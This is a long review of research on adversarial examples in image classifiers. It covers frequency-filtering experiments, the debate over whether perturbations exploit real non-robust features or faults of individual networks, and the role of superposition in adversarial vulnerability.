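The largest gap was 28 percentage points, for the network trained on randomly filtered pictures. After ordinary training, the gap was 18 points. The gaps were smaller on SVHN, at 6.4 points after ordinary training and a maximum of 7.9. The 92-layer network had a gap of 20 points on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, so depth made little difference.

Most of the gap comes from the ordinary network's reliance on detail that it could almost have done without, though part could come from information lost in blurring. A network trained on low-pass pictures classified about 93 percent of them correctly, so the filter leaves enough information for that accuracy. The ordinary network classified only 77 percent correctly, and the difference of about 16 points is due to what it had learned to rely on. On SVHN, the same comparison attributes 3.4 of the 6.4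 points to this reliance.

It is harder to conclude that the detail was superficial. A network may use fine detail that belongs to the object, such as the texture of fur, and fail when a filter removes it. The filters also leave artifacts, which may themselves have misled the networks. Jo and Bengio judged by eye that the objects were still recognizable, without testing this on people.

The ordinary network also depended on lower frequencies. Deleting a tenth of the components across all scales roughly doubled its error. The experiment changed the pictures' frequency content but did not measure whether the features were robust to small perturbations.

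Training on all three versions of the CIFAR-10 images together nearly closed the accuracy gap between them, while barely reducing accuracy on unfiltered images. Jo and Bengio doubted that this training made the networks learn anything more abstract. They compared it to training on one kind of adversarial example, which does not protect a network against every other kind, and suspected that a new filter would open a new gap. They also cautioned against comparing networks directly with people, who have seen objects under a far wider range of conditions.

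### Small perturbations as one case of changed conditions

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks extended the argument in a 2019 comment on Ilyas and colleagues' work. Researchers who study distribution shift, meaning any difference between a model's training data and the data it is later given, already widely accepted that models fail because they rely on superficial correlations. Gilmer and Hendrycks argued that adversarial perturbations are a special case of distribution shift, namely the worst shift an attacker can find within a small distance of the original picture. They cited the networks that Yin and colleagues trained on nearly invisible detail as evidence that ordinary photographs contain many such correlations.

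If hidden features are superficial shortcuts, robustness to small perturbations is too narrow a target. Gilmer and Hendrycks pointed out that adversarial training lowered accuracy on images with simulated fog from 85.7 to 55.3 percent. It also made networks worse at handling changes in contrast and low-frequency noise. In their view, adversarially trained networks rely on different superficial statistics, and researchers need harder and more varied tests to identify them. The fog result suggests that a feature can be robust to every perturbation within ε and still be a shortcut.

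Engstrom and colleagues agreed with much of this in their reply. They accepted that models should withstand far more than small perturbations, and they welcomed the high-frequency result as another case of networks relying on useful patterns that look meaningless to people. They disagreed mainly about what researchers had believed until then. They wrote that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect of the models, such as a decision boundary that runs too close to the data, and had expected it to disappear in better models.

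The two sides therefore disagree more about what counts as "superficial" than about the experiments. A pattern that predicts the labels of clear photographs but fails in fog can be described as a predictive feature or as a superficial shortcut. Calling it a shortcut assumes that the model should also work in fog.

### Requiring several ways of learning to use a feature

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts a feature as truly useful only if several different learning methods can use it. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on labels both supplied and evaluated the non-robust features, so a quirk of learning from labels could be mistaken for a property of the images.

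They compared four ways of learning:

- Supervised learning trains a network to predict labels.
- Contrastive learning trains it to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, and different outputs for different pictures.
- Masked-image learning trains it to fill in hidden patches of a picture.
- Diffusion learning trains it to predict the noise that someone has added to a picture.

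Only supervised learning needs labels. The other methods are self-supervised and their networks don't output classes, so Li, Wang and colleagues scored each trained network by training a linear classifier, with labels, on its outputs. They call this classifier's accuracy on test pictures the usefulness U. They use "feature" in an unusual sense, to mean a filter g that turns one picture into another, keeping only some of the content. In practice, they compared the robust and non-robust data sets, which they rebuilt with Ilyas and colleagues' recipe.

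Some ways of learning give lower accuracy than others even on complete pictures. To correct for this, they divide by the accuracy that the same way of learning, T, reaches on the original data:

relative usefulness of g under T = U(g, T) / U(original pictures, T)

If contrastive learning reaches 80 percent accuracy on the original pictures and 40 percent on the filtered ones, the relative usefulness is 0.5. Cross-paradigm relative usefulness is the lowest of the four paradigms' values, so a feature scores well only if all four can use it. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs.

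| Data set | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion | Reported minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.134 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the reported minimum scores are 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust features, but the lowest individual scores are 0.691 and 0.074. Robust features score much higher in either case. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust set did slightly better than the robust set for supervised learning and much worse for the other kinds of learning. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features resemble shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

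The non-robust scores on CIFAR-10 are low but not worthless. A network that reaches 80 percent on the original pictures would get a relative usefulness of about 0.13 by guessing, while diffusion learning scored 0.512. A low score from any one way of learning is also enough to make the minimum low. A pattern could be an excellent guide to an object's name but contribute nothing to filling in missing patches.

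### Missing signal or poor extraction?

There is a more specific reason to doubt the inference. In the non-robust set, a picture labeled "cat" might show a truck and contain a faint pattern that a supervised network classifies as "cat". Li, Wang and colleagues limited the total change to 0.5, as in the wrong-label experiments.

The main training of a contrastive network uses no labels. The network only has to match two altered copies of the same picture, and the visible truck is enough for that. A masked-image network is trained to lower the squared error of its reconstruction, and failing to learn a pattern of this size adds less than 0.0001 per pixel value to that error. Neither kind of training does much to preserve the pattern in the network's outputs. The linear classifier must then predict "cat" from outputs that mostly describe a truck, which would be difficult even if the pattern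 were an excellent sign of real cats.

The robust set does not have this problem, because its visible content agrees with the labels. So the useful content of the two sets differs in size and visibility as well as in robustness. The low scores show that self-supervised networks make little use of faint patterns extracted from a supervised network, but they don't show that such patterns fail to predict labels.

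Li, Wang and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from each self-supervised network. Features from a contrastive network gave 60.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when another contrastive network learned from them, but 18.7 percent with supervised learning and about chance with masked-image learning. The low supervised score is hard to explain if the features are real signal, because supervised training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts its training labels. One possible explanation is that contrastive learning separates individual pictures, so the extracted patterns may identify the picture more than its class.

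Their tests of transfer do not use the extracted data sets. Perturbations computed for one supervised network misled supervised networks with different architectures, but rarely misled networks trained in a different way, even when the architecture was the same. This supports the idea that how a network is trained affects which fragile features it learns, and it limits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer to networks trained in similar ways.

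Some of the apparent separation between ways of learning, however, comes from the choice of attack. Perturbations that attacked the full contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5 to 70.3 percent. A simpler attack, which only pushed the network's output away from its output for the original picture, lowered accuracy to 33.2 percent. A direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8 percent.

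### The robust set under a stronger attack

Li, Wang and colleagues also challenged the 2019 finding that ordinary training on the robust set gives a fairly robust network. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, because projected gradient descent can miss perturbations when a network's gradients are misleading. At the perturbation limit Ilyas and colleagues had used, ε = 0.5, their network kept 15.7 percent accuracy under projected gradient descent but only 3.7 percent under AutoAttack.

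After revising the experiment, the researchers reported 18.9 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 21.9 percent that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with a weaker attack. The original figure was therefore not mainly due to the weaker attack. In a separate comparison, randomly flipping and cropping the training images raised accuracy under attack from 8.2 to 19.5 percent. Even the higher figure is far below the 70.9 percent for Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

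Self-supervised models gained no clear benefit from training on the robust set. When AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 4/255, contrastive learning had an accuracy of 0.2 percent with either the robust set or the original pictures. Masked-image learning reached 2.7 percent with the robust set and 2.3 percent with the original pictures, while diffusion learning reached 2.5 and 3.4 percent. Li, Wang and colleagues infer that robust features alone are not enough, and that a defence also has to change how the model trains.

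*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) responds to this inference by repeating the 2019 experiments. It confirmed that networks can learn from the non-robust set, reaching 81.5 percent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Under adversarial changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, a network trained on the robust set kept 2.0 percent accuracy, compared with 61.6 percent for an adversarially trained network.

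To find out why, they checked whether successful attacks on the network trained on the robust set also changed the combined output of four more networks trained the same way from different random starting weights. At 8/255, more than 90% of the attacks noticeably changed that output. The researchers take this as a sign that the attacks manipulate predictive features the networks share. They then used the attacked network as the filter for a new "robust" data set, and the pictures in this new set looked much more like those in the non-robust set.

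This evidence suggests that ordinary training on the robust set brings fragile features back. The researchers' explanation is that robust features can be built out of fragile ones, so a picture doesn't determine which kind a network will use. If they are right, the weakness of the robust set shows that the recipe cannot isolate robust features, but not how well a network would do using only those features. For the same reason, it is risky to treat the non-robust set as a complete sample of the fragile features in photographs.

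### Networks trained without labels

Self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, do not seem much harder to fool than supervised ones, which suggests that fragile features don't come only from learning with labels. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised networks with a supervised one, all with the ResNet-50 architecture and trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Averaged over several attacks, the supervised network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 34.5 percent, a relative loss of 55 percent. The self-supervised networks had relative losses of between 46 and 57 percent.

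Çağatan and colleagues describe the self-supervised networks as generally more robust, and five of the seven lost a smaller share of their accuracy than the supervised one. MoCoV3, a contrastive network, did best, falling from 74.6 to 40.5 percent. Of the other two, DINO did about as badly as the supervised network and SwAV did slightly worse. When the researchers used the same networks to outline objects in photographs, each lost between 73 and 78 percent of its score under attack.

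Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, likewise found that contrastive features resist perturbations better than supervised ones. Learning without labels seems to reduce the fragility somewhat but not eliminate it. This is more consistent with each way of learning having its own fragile features than with only supervised networks having them. It doesn't show whether the features are useful, because an attack on a self-supervised network could exploit a fault in the network instead of a useful feature.

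Fourier filters avoid the extraction problem because they remove the same frequencies regardless of which network processes the images afterwards, but they can't separate robust features from fragile ones.

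## The view that many perturbations are faults of the particular network

The third view is that many perturbations only find places where one network's answer happens to be wrong. The first two views instead treat a successful perturbation as a sign of some pattern in the images, whether lasting or superficial. Training sets millions of weights from a limited number of pictures, so a network's answers to pictures slightly different from those are partly accidental and can be wrong without any such pattern. This view can be tested by training the network again from different starting weights, which should make these errors disappear.

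### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran looked for perturbations of this kind. An ordinary attack that changes a network's label for a picture from "dog" to "plane" follows the gradient of the loss, which probably includes some real signs of planes. Planes usually appear against blue sky, for example, so the attack may make the dog picture slightly bluer. The added blue would push any network trained on the same pictures toward "plane".

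To cancel such shared evidence, Nakkiran trained ten more networks with the same architecture, ResNet-18, and made the attack minimize

L(f, x, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten others, and y is the true class. The attack must change f's output to "plane" while keeping the output of the other ten at "dog". A blue tint would push f toward "plane", but it would also push the other ten away from "dog", so the attack is unlikely to add it.

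Nakkiran then tried the perturbations on a newly trained network outside the group of ten, and repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which new networks train on perturbed pictures labelled with the class after the true one. The perturbations were limited either to a change of 8/255 in any pixel value (the L∞ limit) or to 2.5 for the square root of the sum of squared changes (the L2 limit).

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | After training: matches true labels | After training: matches shifted labels |
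|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| With ten networks, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| With ten networks, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fooled its target network almost every time but almost never worked on other networks. Networks trained on the images it produced learned to associate the visible shapes with the wrong labels, so they predicted the true labels less often than the 10 percent expected from guessing.

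Part of that last result may come from how the pictures were made. Requiring the ten networks to keep answering "dog" favors changes that add faint signs of a dog, so the pictures may contain more hidden evidence for the true class than they did before. That would make a new network even more likely to learn the shifted labels. But the attacked network still answers "plane" despite that evidence, so it must have weaknesses that the other networks lack. This doesn't show how often ordinary attacks use such weaknesses, and the high transfer rates of those attacks suggest that they often exploit something the networks share.

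### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a data set without any fragile pattern. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either white, with pixel values near 1, or black, with values near −1. Each value varies randomly by up to 0.1, and a tenth of the images are mislabeled. The useful feature is overall brightness, which is easy to see and has the lowest possible spatial frequency. No change smaller than 0.9 per pixel value can reverse it.

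A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these squares was robust after a single pass through the data. It eventually fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel value then flipped its prediction on almost every test image.

The network becomes vulnerable because it fits the wrong labels. A mislabelled white square differs from a correctly labelled one only in its random noise, so the network must give opposite answers to two nearly identical images. Its output must then change very steeply with the pixel values, and an attacker can exploit that steepness on other images. Nakkiran found that the example works only with noise in both the pixels and the labels.

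The squares are also an example of a gap that Goh found in Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature. If the overfitted network still classifies most unaltered squares correctly, its own output counts as a non-robust feature. Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous, because every data set has "non-robust features" in this sense.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues called the squares a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, a possibility their own account allows for.

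### How often ordinary attacks exploit faults

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford and colleagues tried to measure the mix. They used the same comparison as in their test of the robust data set, with four more networks trained from different starting weights, and scored every successful perturbation by how much it changed the average of the four outputs:

score = change caused by the perturbation ÷ typical difference between unaltered pictures of the two classes

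Crawford and colleagues measure both quantities with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of class probabilities are identical. If a perturbation turns "cat" into "deer" and scores 1, the four networks' output has changed as much as it would between a real cat and a real deer. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly affects the four networks, and they call such a perturbation an adversarial bug. For CIFAR-10 networks, the table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10. A dash means they did not report that combination.

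| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Sharpness-aware | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Ordinary, on the robust data set | – | 40.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | – | – |
| Adversarial | – | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network, most successful perturbations are bugs when the limit on their size is 1/255, and almost none are when it is 8/255. But the network still classified 66.5 percent of the pictures correctly at 1/255, so the bugs affect a minority of pictures. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a predictive feature, and that gradient attacks switch to altering predictive features once the limit is large enough.

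The bugs still exist at a limit of 8/255. A perturbation of 1/255 that fools the network is within this larger limit, but the attack keeps changing the perturbation and ends on a different one. The score applies to that final perturbation, which can be much larger than the smallest one that would have worked.

The method also equates "shared by retrained networks" with "present in the data". It would therefore misclassify a fault that every network of the same design develops, or a real pattern that only one of the five networks learned. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail for some architectures and data sets, and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

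Crawford and colleagues found two other differences between the kinds of perturbation. One is how well the perturbations survive small changes to the picture. They perturbed test pictures by up to 16/255, then applied the same kinds of random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. After an ordinary attack, the network still gave the attacker's label to 95.1 percent of the pictures. After an attack built with Nakkiran's method, it did so for only 3.9 percent and went back to the correct answer for 85.7 percent.

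The other difference is in the loss for the attacker's label around the perturbed picture. For bugs, this loss has a sharp minimum, so small random changes to the pixels quickly raise it. Perturbations that alter shared features have wider minima, much like those around ordinary pictures.

This suggested a test with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The method raised accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5 to 79.1 percent and more than halved the share of bugs, but it did not make the predictive features harder to alter. Altering them took an average change of 0.013 per pixel value with or without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

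Bugs also do not explain why the network trained on the robust data set is so poorly protected, since they make up fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks on it at 8/255.

### Three features in two dimensions

Comparing retrained networks cannot reveal a fault that they all share. One such fault may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In this literature, a feature is a quantity that the network represents as a direction in the space of its internal activations.

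Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to store three features. It can give each one an arrow of length 1 in a plane, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. To store a picture, the network multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature and adds up the results. To read a feature back, it measures how far the sum extends along that feature's arrow. Two arrows at 120 degrees have a dot product of −0.5, so with strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃,

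reading of feature 1 = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 0.6, the three readings are 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3. Setting negative readings to zero, as many networks do, recovers the original strengths exactly. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

Now suppose the network reports feature 1 as present when its reading is above 0.5, and an attacker can change each strength by 0.06. If every feature had its own dimension, the attacker could only lower the reading from 0.6 to 0.54, and the network would still report feature 1. In the shared plane, the attacker can also raise the unrelated features 2 and 3 by 0.06 each, which lowers the reading by another 0.06. The reading drops to 0.48, and the network misses feature 1.

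Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the general formula. With vⱼ for the arrow of feature j, its reading is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all the other features i

Each term in the sum may be tiny, but an attacker can give them all the same sign. This rarely happens in ordinary pictures, because most features are absent from any one picture.

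### Tests in toy models

Researchers can measure superposition exactly only in toy models, which are very small networks trained on invented data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 toy models to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied how rare the features were in the data, since a model stores more features when each one is rarer. They then attacked each model with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. The attacks worsened reconstruction more in models with more superposition, though vulnerability dipped where the models stored features in opposite pairs.

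Varying the rarity of the features also changes the data used to measure robustness. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the trend rather than create it. They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training made the models store fewer features per dimension. Of the two models they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust one.

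Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task in which the correct class is the one with the most total evidence in the input. They could recompute the correct class after every perturbation, so they knew that a successful attack had caused an error and not a real change of class. The network had to pass the evidence for k classes through a layer with m dimensions. When m was smaller than k, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched the ones predicted from the overlaps between the classes' directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0). When m was equal to k, the network gave each class its own direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

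In their experiments, when the inputs were independent of each other, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33 percent. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent of attacks transferred. So a fault can transfer if the data cause every network to develop the same one. This makes transfer weaker evidence for the real-signal view, and Crawford and colleagues' score would count such a fault as a feature of the data.

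*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two accounts. Elimadi used the same kind of toy model as Gorton and Lewis, but with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones that were one-thirtieth the size. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of feature rarity tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store.

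In this experiment, "non-robust" only means faint. The model reconstructs its inputs rather than predicting labels, so no feature is useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. A faint feature contributes about 900 times less to the squared error than a strong one, so dropping it adds little error. The 100 inputs have no positions in an image, so spatial frequency has no role in the result, although Elimadi describes non-robust features as high-frequency.

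### Tests in image networks

The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. They could not measure superposition in these networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a small number of learned features. The activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could not think of another explanation, but adversarial training might simplify activations in ways that have little to do with superposition.

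They also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent raised the average from 126 for unaltered pictures to 351. A one-step attack raised it only to 128. The large increase fits the idea that strong attacks activate many unrelated features, but it could also mean that the perturbed picture now contains hidden patterns from two classes.

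If Elimadi's result carries over to real networks, the ResNet-18 comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Adversarial training would remove fragile features and overlap together, and either change could account for the gain in robustness. Testing the explanations separately would require changing the amount of superposition in a full-sized network without changing its features, and Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for this.

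Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. Every class has a direction in this layer. An attack that makes the model label a truck as a car also raises or lowers the scores of other classes, such as "horse" and "ship", and the researchers checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted these changes. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

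The strongest correlation came from the two-dimensional network, which was only 58.7 percent accurate, compared with 89.3 percent for the ten-dimensional one. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It rose from 0.14 at the weakest setting, where the network effectively used about 29 dimensions, to 0.79 at the strongest, where it used about 6. Overlap between classes therefore predicts the side effects of attacks well in heavily compressed networks but poorly in less compressed ones. These figures cover only the last layer, and predicting side effects does not show what made the network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but may not be necessary.

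### Are single neurons cleaner than that?

Much of the original case for superposition rested on neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known, in the early image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread this evidence. In the new reading, reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), that neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

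Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent of those in the new version were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller networks represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and the linguist Chris Potts dismissed it as little more than a hunch.

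The other evidence comes from language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative activations of a neuron, counted separately) in one such model have one main function, though the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the writer of the fourth Gospel, but it added the name "John" in both cases.

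For image models, these findings weaken the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into neurons at random. They do not rule out superposition, because features can overlap as directions even if each neuron has a clear function. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in the neurons of language models, but something like it in the shared channel that carries information between layers. In image networks, some overlap is unavoidable at the output. ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions in its last layer and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the class directions cannot all be at right angles. Some of this overlap may be sensible, since two breeds of dog should have similar directions.

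A neuron that responds only to cars in ordinary photographs may still respond to a photograph of a dog with a tiny perturbation. An attacker might also combine thousands of weak activations that normally cancel out. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a language model to zero and found that its average loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They conclude that strong activations account for most of the model's performance. But their result is an average over ordinary text, so it does not rule out an attack that searches for the worst case.

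### How far both views can be right

The real-signal view and the fault view can both be right, as long as neither is taken to explain every perturbation. The example with 10,000 weak pixels has a single averaged feature and no overlap, and the fragility comes entirely from the data. In the black and white squares, the data are robust and the fragility comes from overfitting. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, the fragility comes from storing too many classes in too few dimensions. Any one of these causes is enough to make a network fragile, and a network trained on photographs could have all three.

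The wrong-label experiments limit how far accidents of one network can explain ordinary attacks on such networks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the fixed-target experiment, their network classified 33.4 percent of the unaltered test pictures correctly, lower than the original 43.7 percent but far above chance. With perturbations built by Nakkiran's method, accuracy was 7.8 percent. Ordinary perturbations must therefore contain information about the classes that a new network can use, at least at the sizes used in these experiments. At 1/255, most successful perturbations barely affect retrained networks, so the fault view is better supported there.

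Superposition is harder to assign to one side. Gorton and Lewis suggest that new networks learn from wrongly labelled pictures because the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with each other. They did not test this, but if they are right, the features are real signal and the fault lies in how the network stores them. A network with enough room to keep its features apart should then lose most of its vulnerability if interference is the main cause, but stay vulnerable if the features themselves are fragile, as happens in the example with the weak pixels.

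## Which frequencies networks can read and which disturb them

The wrong-label experiments sort features by how easily a small perturbation reverses them, so they do not show whether those features are fine or coarse. Filters sort features by spatial frequency. Researchers use filters to answer three different questions, and it is easy to confuse their answers.

### Three ways to use a filter

| Training images | Test images | What the accuracy measures | What can mislead |
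|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Filtered | How much an ordinary network depends on what the filter removed | The network may fail because the images look unfamiliar |
| Filtered | Ordinary | Whether a rule learned from some frequencies still works when the others return | The returning frequencies may drown out a good rule |
| Filtered | Filtered | How much a network can learn about the labels from those frequencies alone | Ordinary networks may not use those frequencies at all |

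Suppose fine detail alone is enough to label half of all test images, while broad shapes are enough to label nearly all of them. An ordinary network might learn only the shapes, and would then have to guess when a filter leaves only fine detail. A network trained and tested on fine detail would get 50 percent. The ordinary network's low score would therefore reflect what it had learned, and would underestimate how many images can be labeled from fine detail.

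### When the high-frequency part decides the label

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then split test images into low-pass and high-pass parts at a radius of 12 cycles per image. They show eight images for which the network labels the original and the high-pass part correctly but the low-pass part incorrectly. To a person, the low-pass part looks almost the same as the original, and barely anything is visible in the high-pass part. Because the researchers selected these examples, the images show that fine detail can determine the network's answer, but not how often it does.

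If a network labels a picture correctly but mislabels its low-pass version, it is not robust on that picture once ε exceeds the distance between the two versions. This argument links high-frequency features to non-robust ones only when the removed part fits within ε.

Fine detail can also make objects harder for a network to recognize. Wang and colleagues tested an object detector on 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Its mean average precision was 35.6 percent on the originals, 27.5 percent on low-pass versions and 10.7 percent on high-pass versions. Yet in 1,684 of the photographs, the detector recognized some objects better after a low-pass filter had removed the high frequencies.

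In a separate experiment, they trained networks on filtered CIFAR-10 images and tested them on ordinary ones. Guessing would score 10 percent.

| Cut-off radius r | Trained on low-pass images | Trained on high-pass images |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between low frequencies and labels generalizes much better than the link between high frequencies and labels. All the networks fitted at least 93 percent of their filtered training images, so the high-pass networks learned something. They were tested only on ordinary images, so the table doesn't show whether they memorized their training images or learned a rule that works on other high-pass images. Jo and Bengio's network reached 93.6 percent in a similar low-pass test with a cut-off of 11, so the low-pass scores also depend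 on the training set-up.

### Labelling photographs from nearly invisible detail

Yin and colleagues trained and tested a network on ImageNet images, using the same filter both times to leave only nearly invisible detail, and it reached about 50 percent accuracy. Another network scored more than 30 percent on low-pass images that looked like blobs of colour. Guessing would score 0.1 percent.

Milder filters reduce accuracy only slightly. A network that received only frequencies up to 22 cycles per image in each direction scored 70.8 percent on ImageNet, compared with 76.2 percent for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, a network limited to frequencies up to 7 cycles scored 92.4 percent, compared with 96.3 percent. Coarse and fine frequencies therefore contain much of the same information about the label, and a network can often classify images without one of them if it is trained that way.

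These results are compatible with the near-chance scores in the table above. Yin and colleagues trained and tested their network on high-pass images. Wang and colleagues also trained their networks on high-pass images, but the test images contained broad areas of light and shade as well, at amplitudes many times larger than those of the detail the networks had learned from. Their training gave them no chance to learn to ignore such areas. A network trained on low-pass images has an easier task, because the high frequencies restored in the test are faint.

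Wang and colleagues also rescaled the filtered training images to the standard range of pixel values. If the fine detail in a picture varies by 0.02 and rescaling stretches it to 0.2, the network learns from patterns ten times stronger than those in ordinary pictures. The two teams also used different data, and a 224-pixel photograph has far more room for fine gratings than a 32-pixel one.

So the near-chance scores are not evidence that fine detail carries little information about the label. The 50 percent result came from a network that had only nearly invisible detail to learn from, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks rely on such detail.

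### What filtering adds to an image

A filter with a hard cut-off leaves ripples, called ringing, beside every sharp edge. An edge is a sum of gratings of all frequencies, and if the sum stops abruptly, the result overshoots the edge by about 9 percent of its height and then oscillates. An ordinary network might process the ripples as texture. Gaussian blur avoids them by weakening high frequencies gradually, but it has no exact boundary between the frequencies it keeps and those it removes.

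Sharp edges contain all frequencies, so a high-pass image also keeps the outlines of large objects as thin lines. High accuracy on such images may therefore come from shape as well as fine texture.

Clipping a high-pass image to the usual range of 0 to 1 deletes about half the pattern, because the image's values average about zero and roughly half are negative. It also creates frequencies that the filter had removed. Adding mid-grey before clipping prevents most of this, but it gives the network an unusually grey, low-contrast image.

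Saving an image with JPEG compression can lower a network's accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an ImageNet network on pictures with heavy random noise. It was 57 percent accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10 percent accurate on the published version of the same test, which uses JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Filtering can likewise lower accuracy by adding slight, unfamiliar artifacts, as well as by removing useful detail.

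### Fine detail in current encoders

Many current systems use an encoder, a large pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests four encoders on images filtered to keep only frequencies of at least 32 cycles per image. The encoders were kept fixed, and a linear classifier was trained on 16 labelled filtered images per class. Average accuracy over 11 data sets was 56.1 percent with DINOv3, 49.5 percent with DINOv2, 44.7 percent with SigLIP and 36.7 percent with CLIP. DINOv3, which learned from images alone, was 65 percent as accurate as it was on ordinary images, while CLIP, which learned from images and captions, was 49 percent as accurate.

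This is stronger evidence about ordinary training than the 2019 ImageNet result, because the encoders could not specialize in high-pass images, yet their outputs contained enough fine detail to predict many labels. But this detail may be visible to people. In an image that spans 12 degrees of the visual field, 32 cycles per image is less than 3 cycles per degree, which is close to where human sensitivity peaks.

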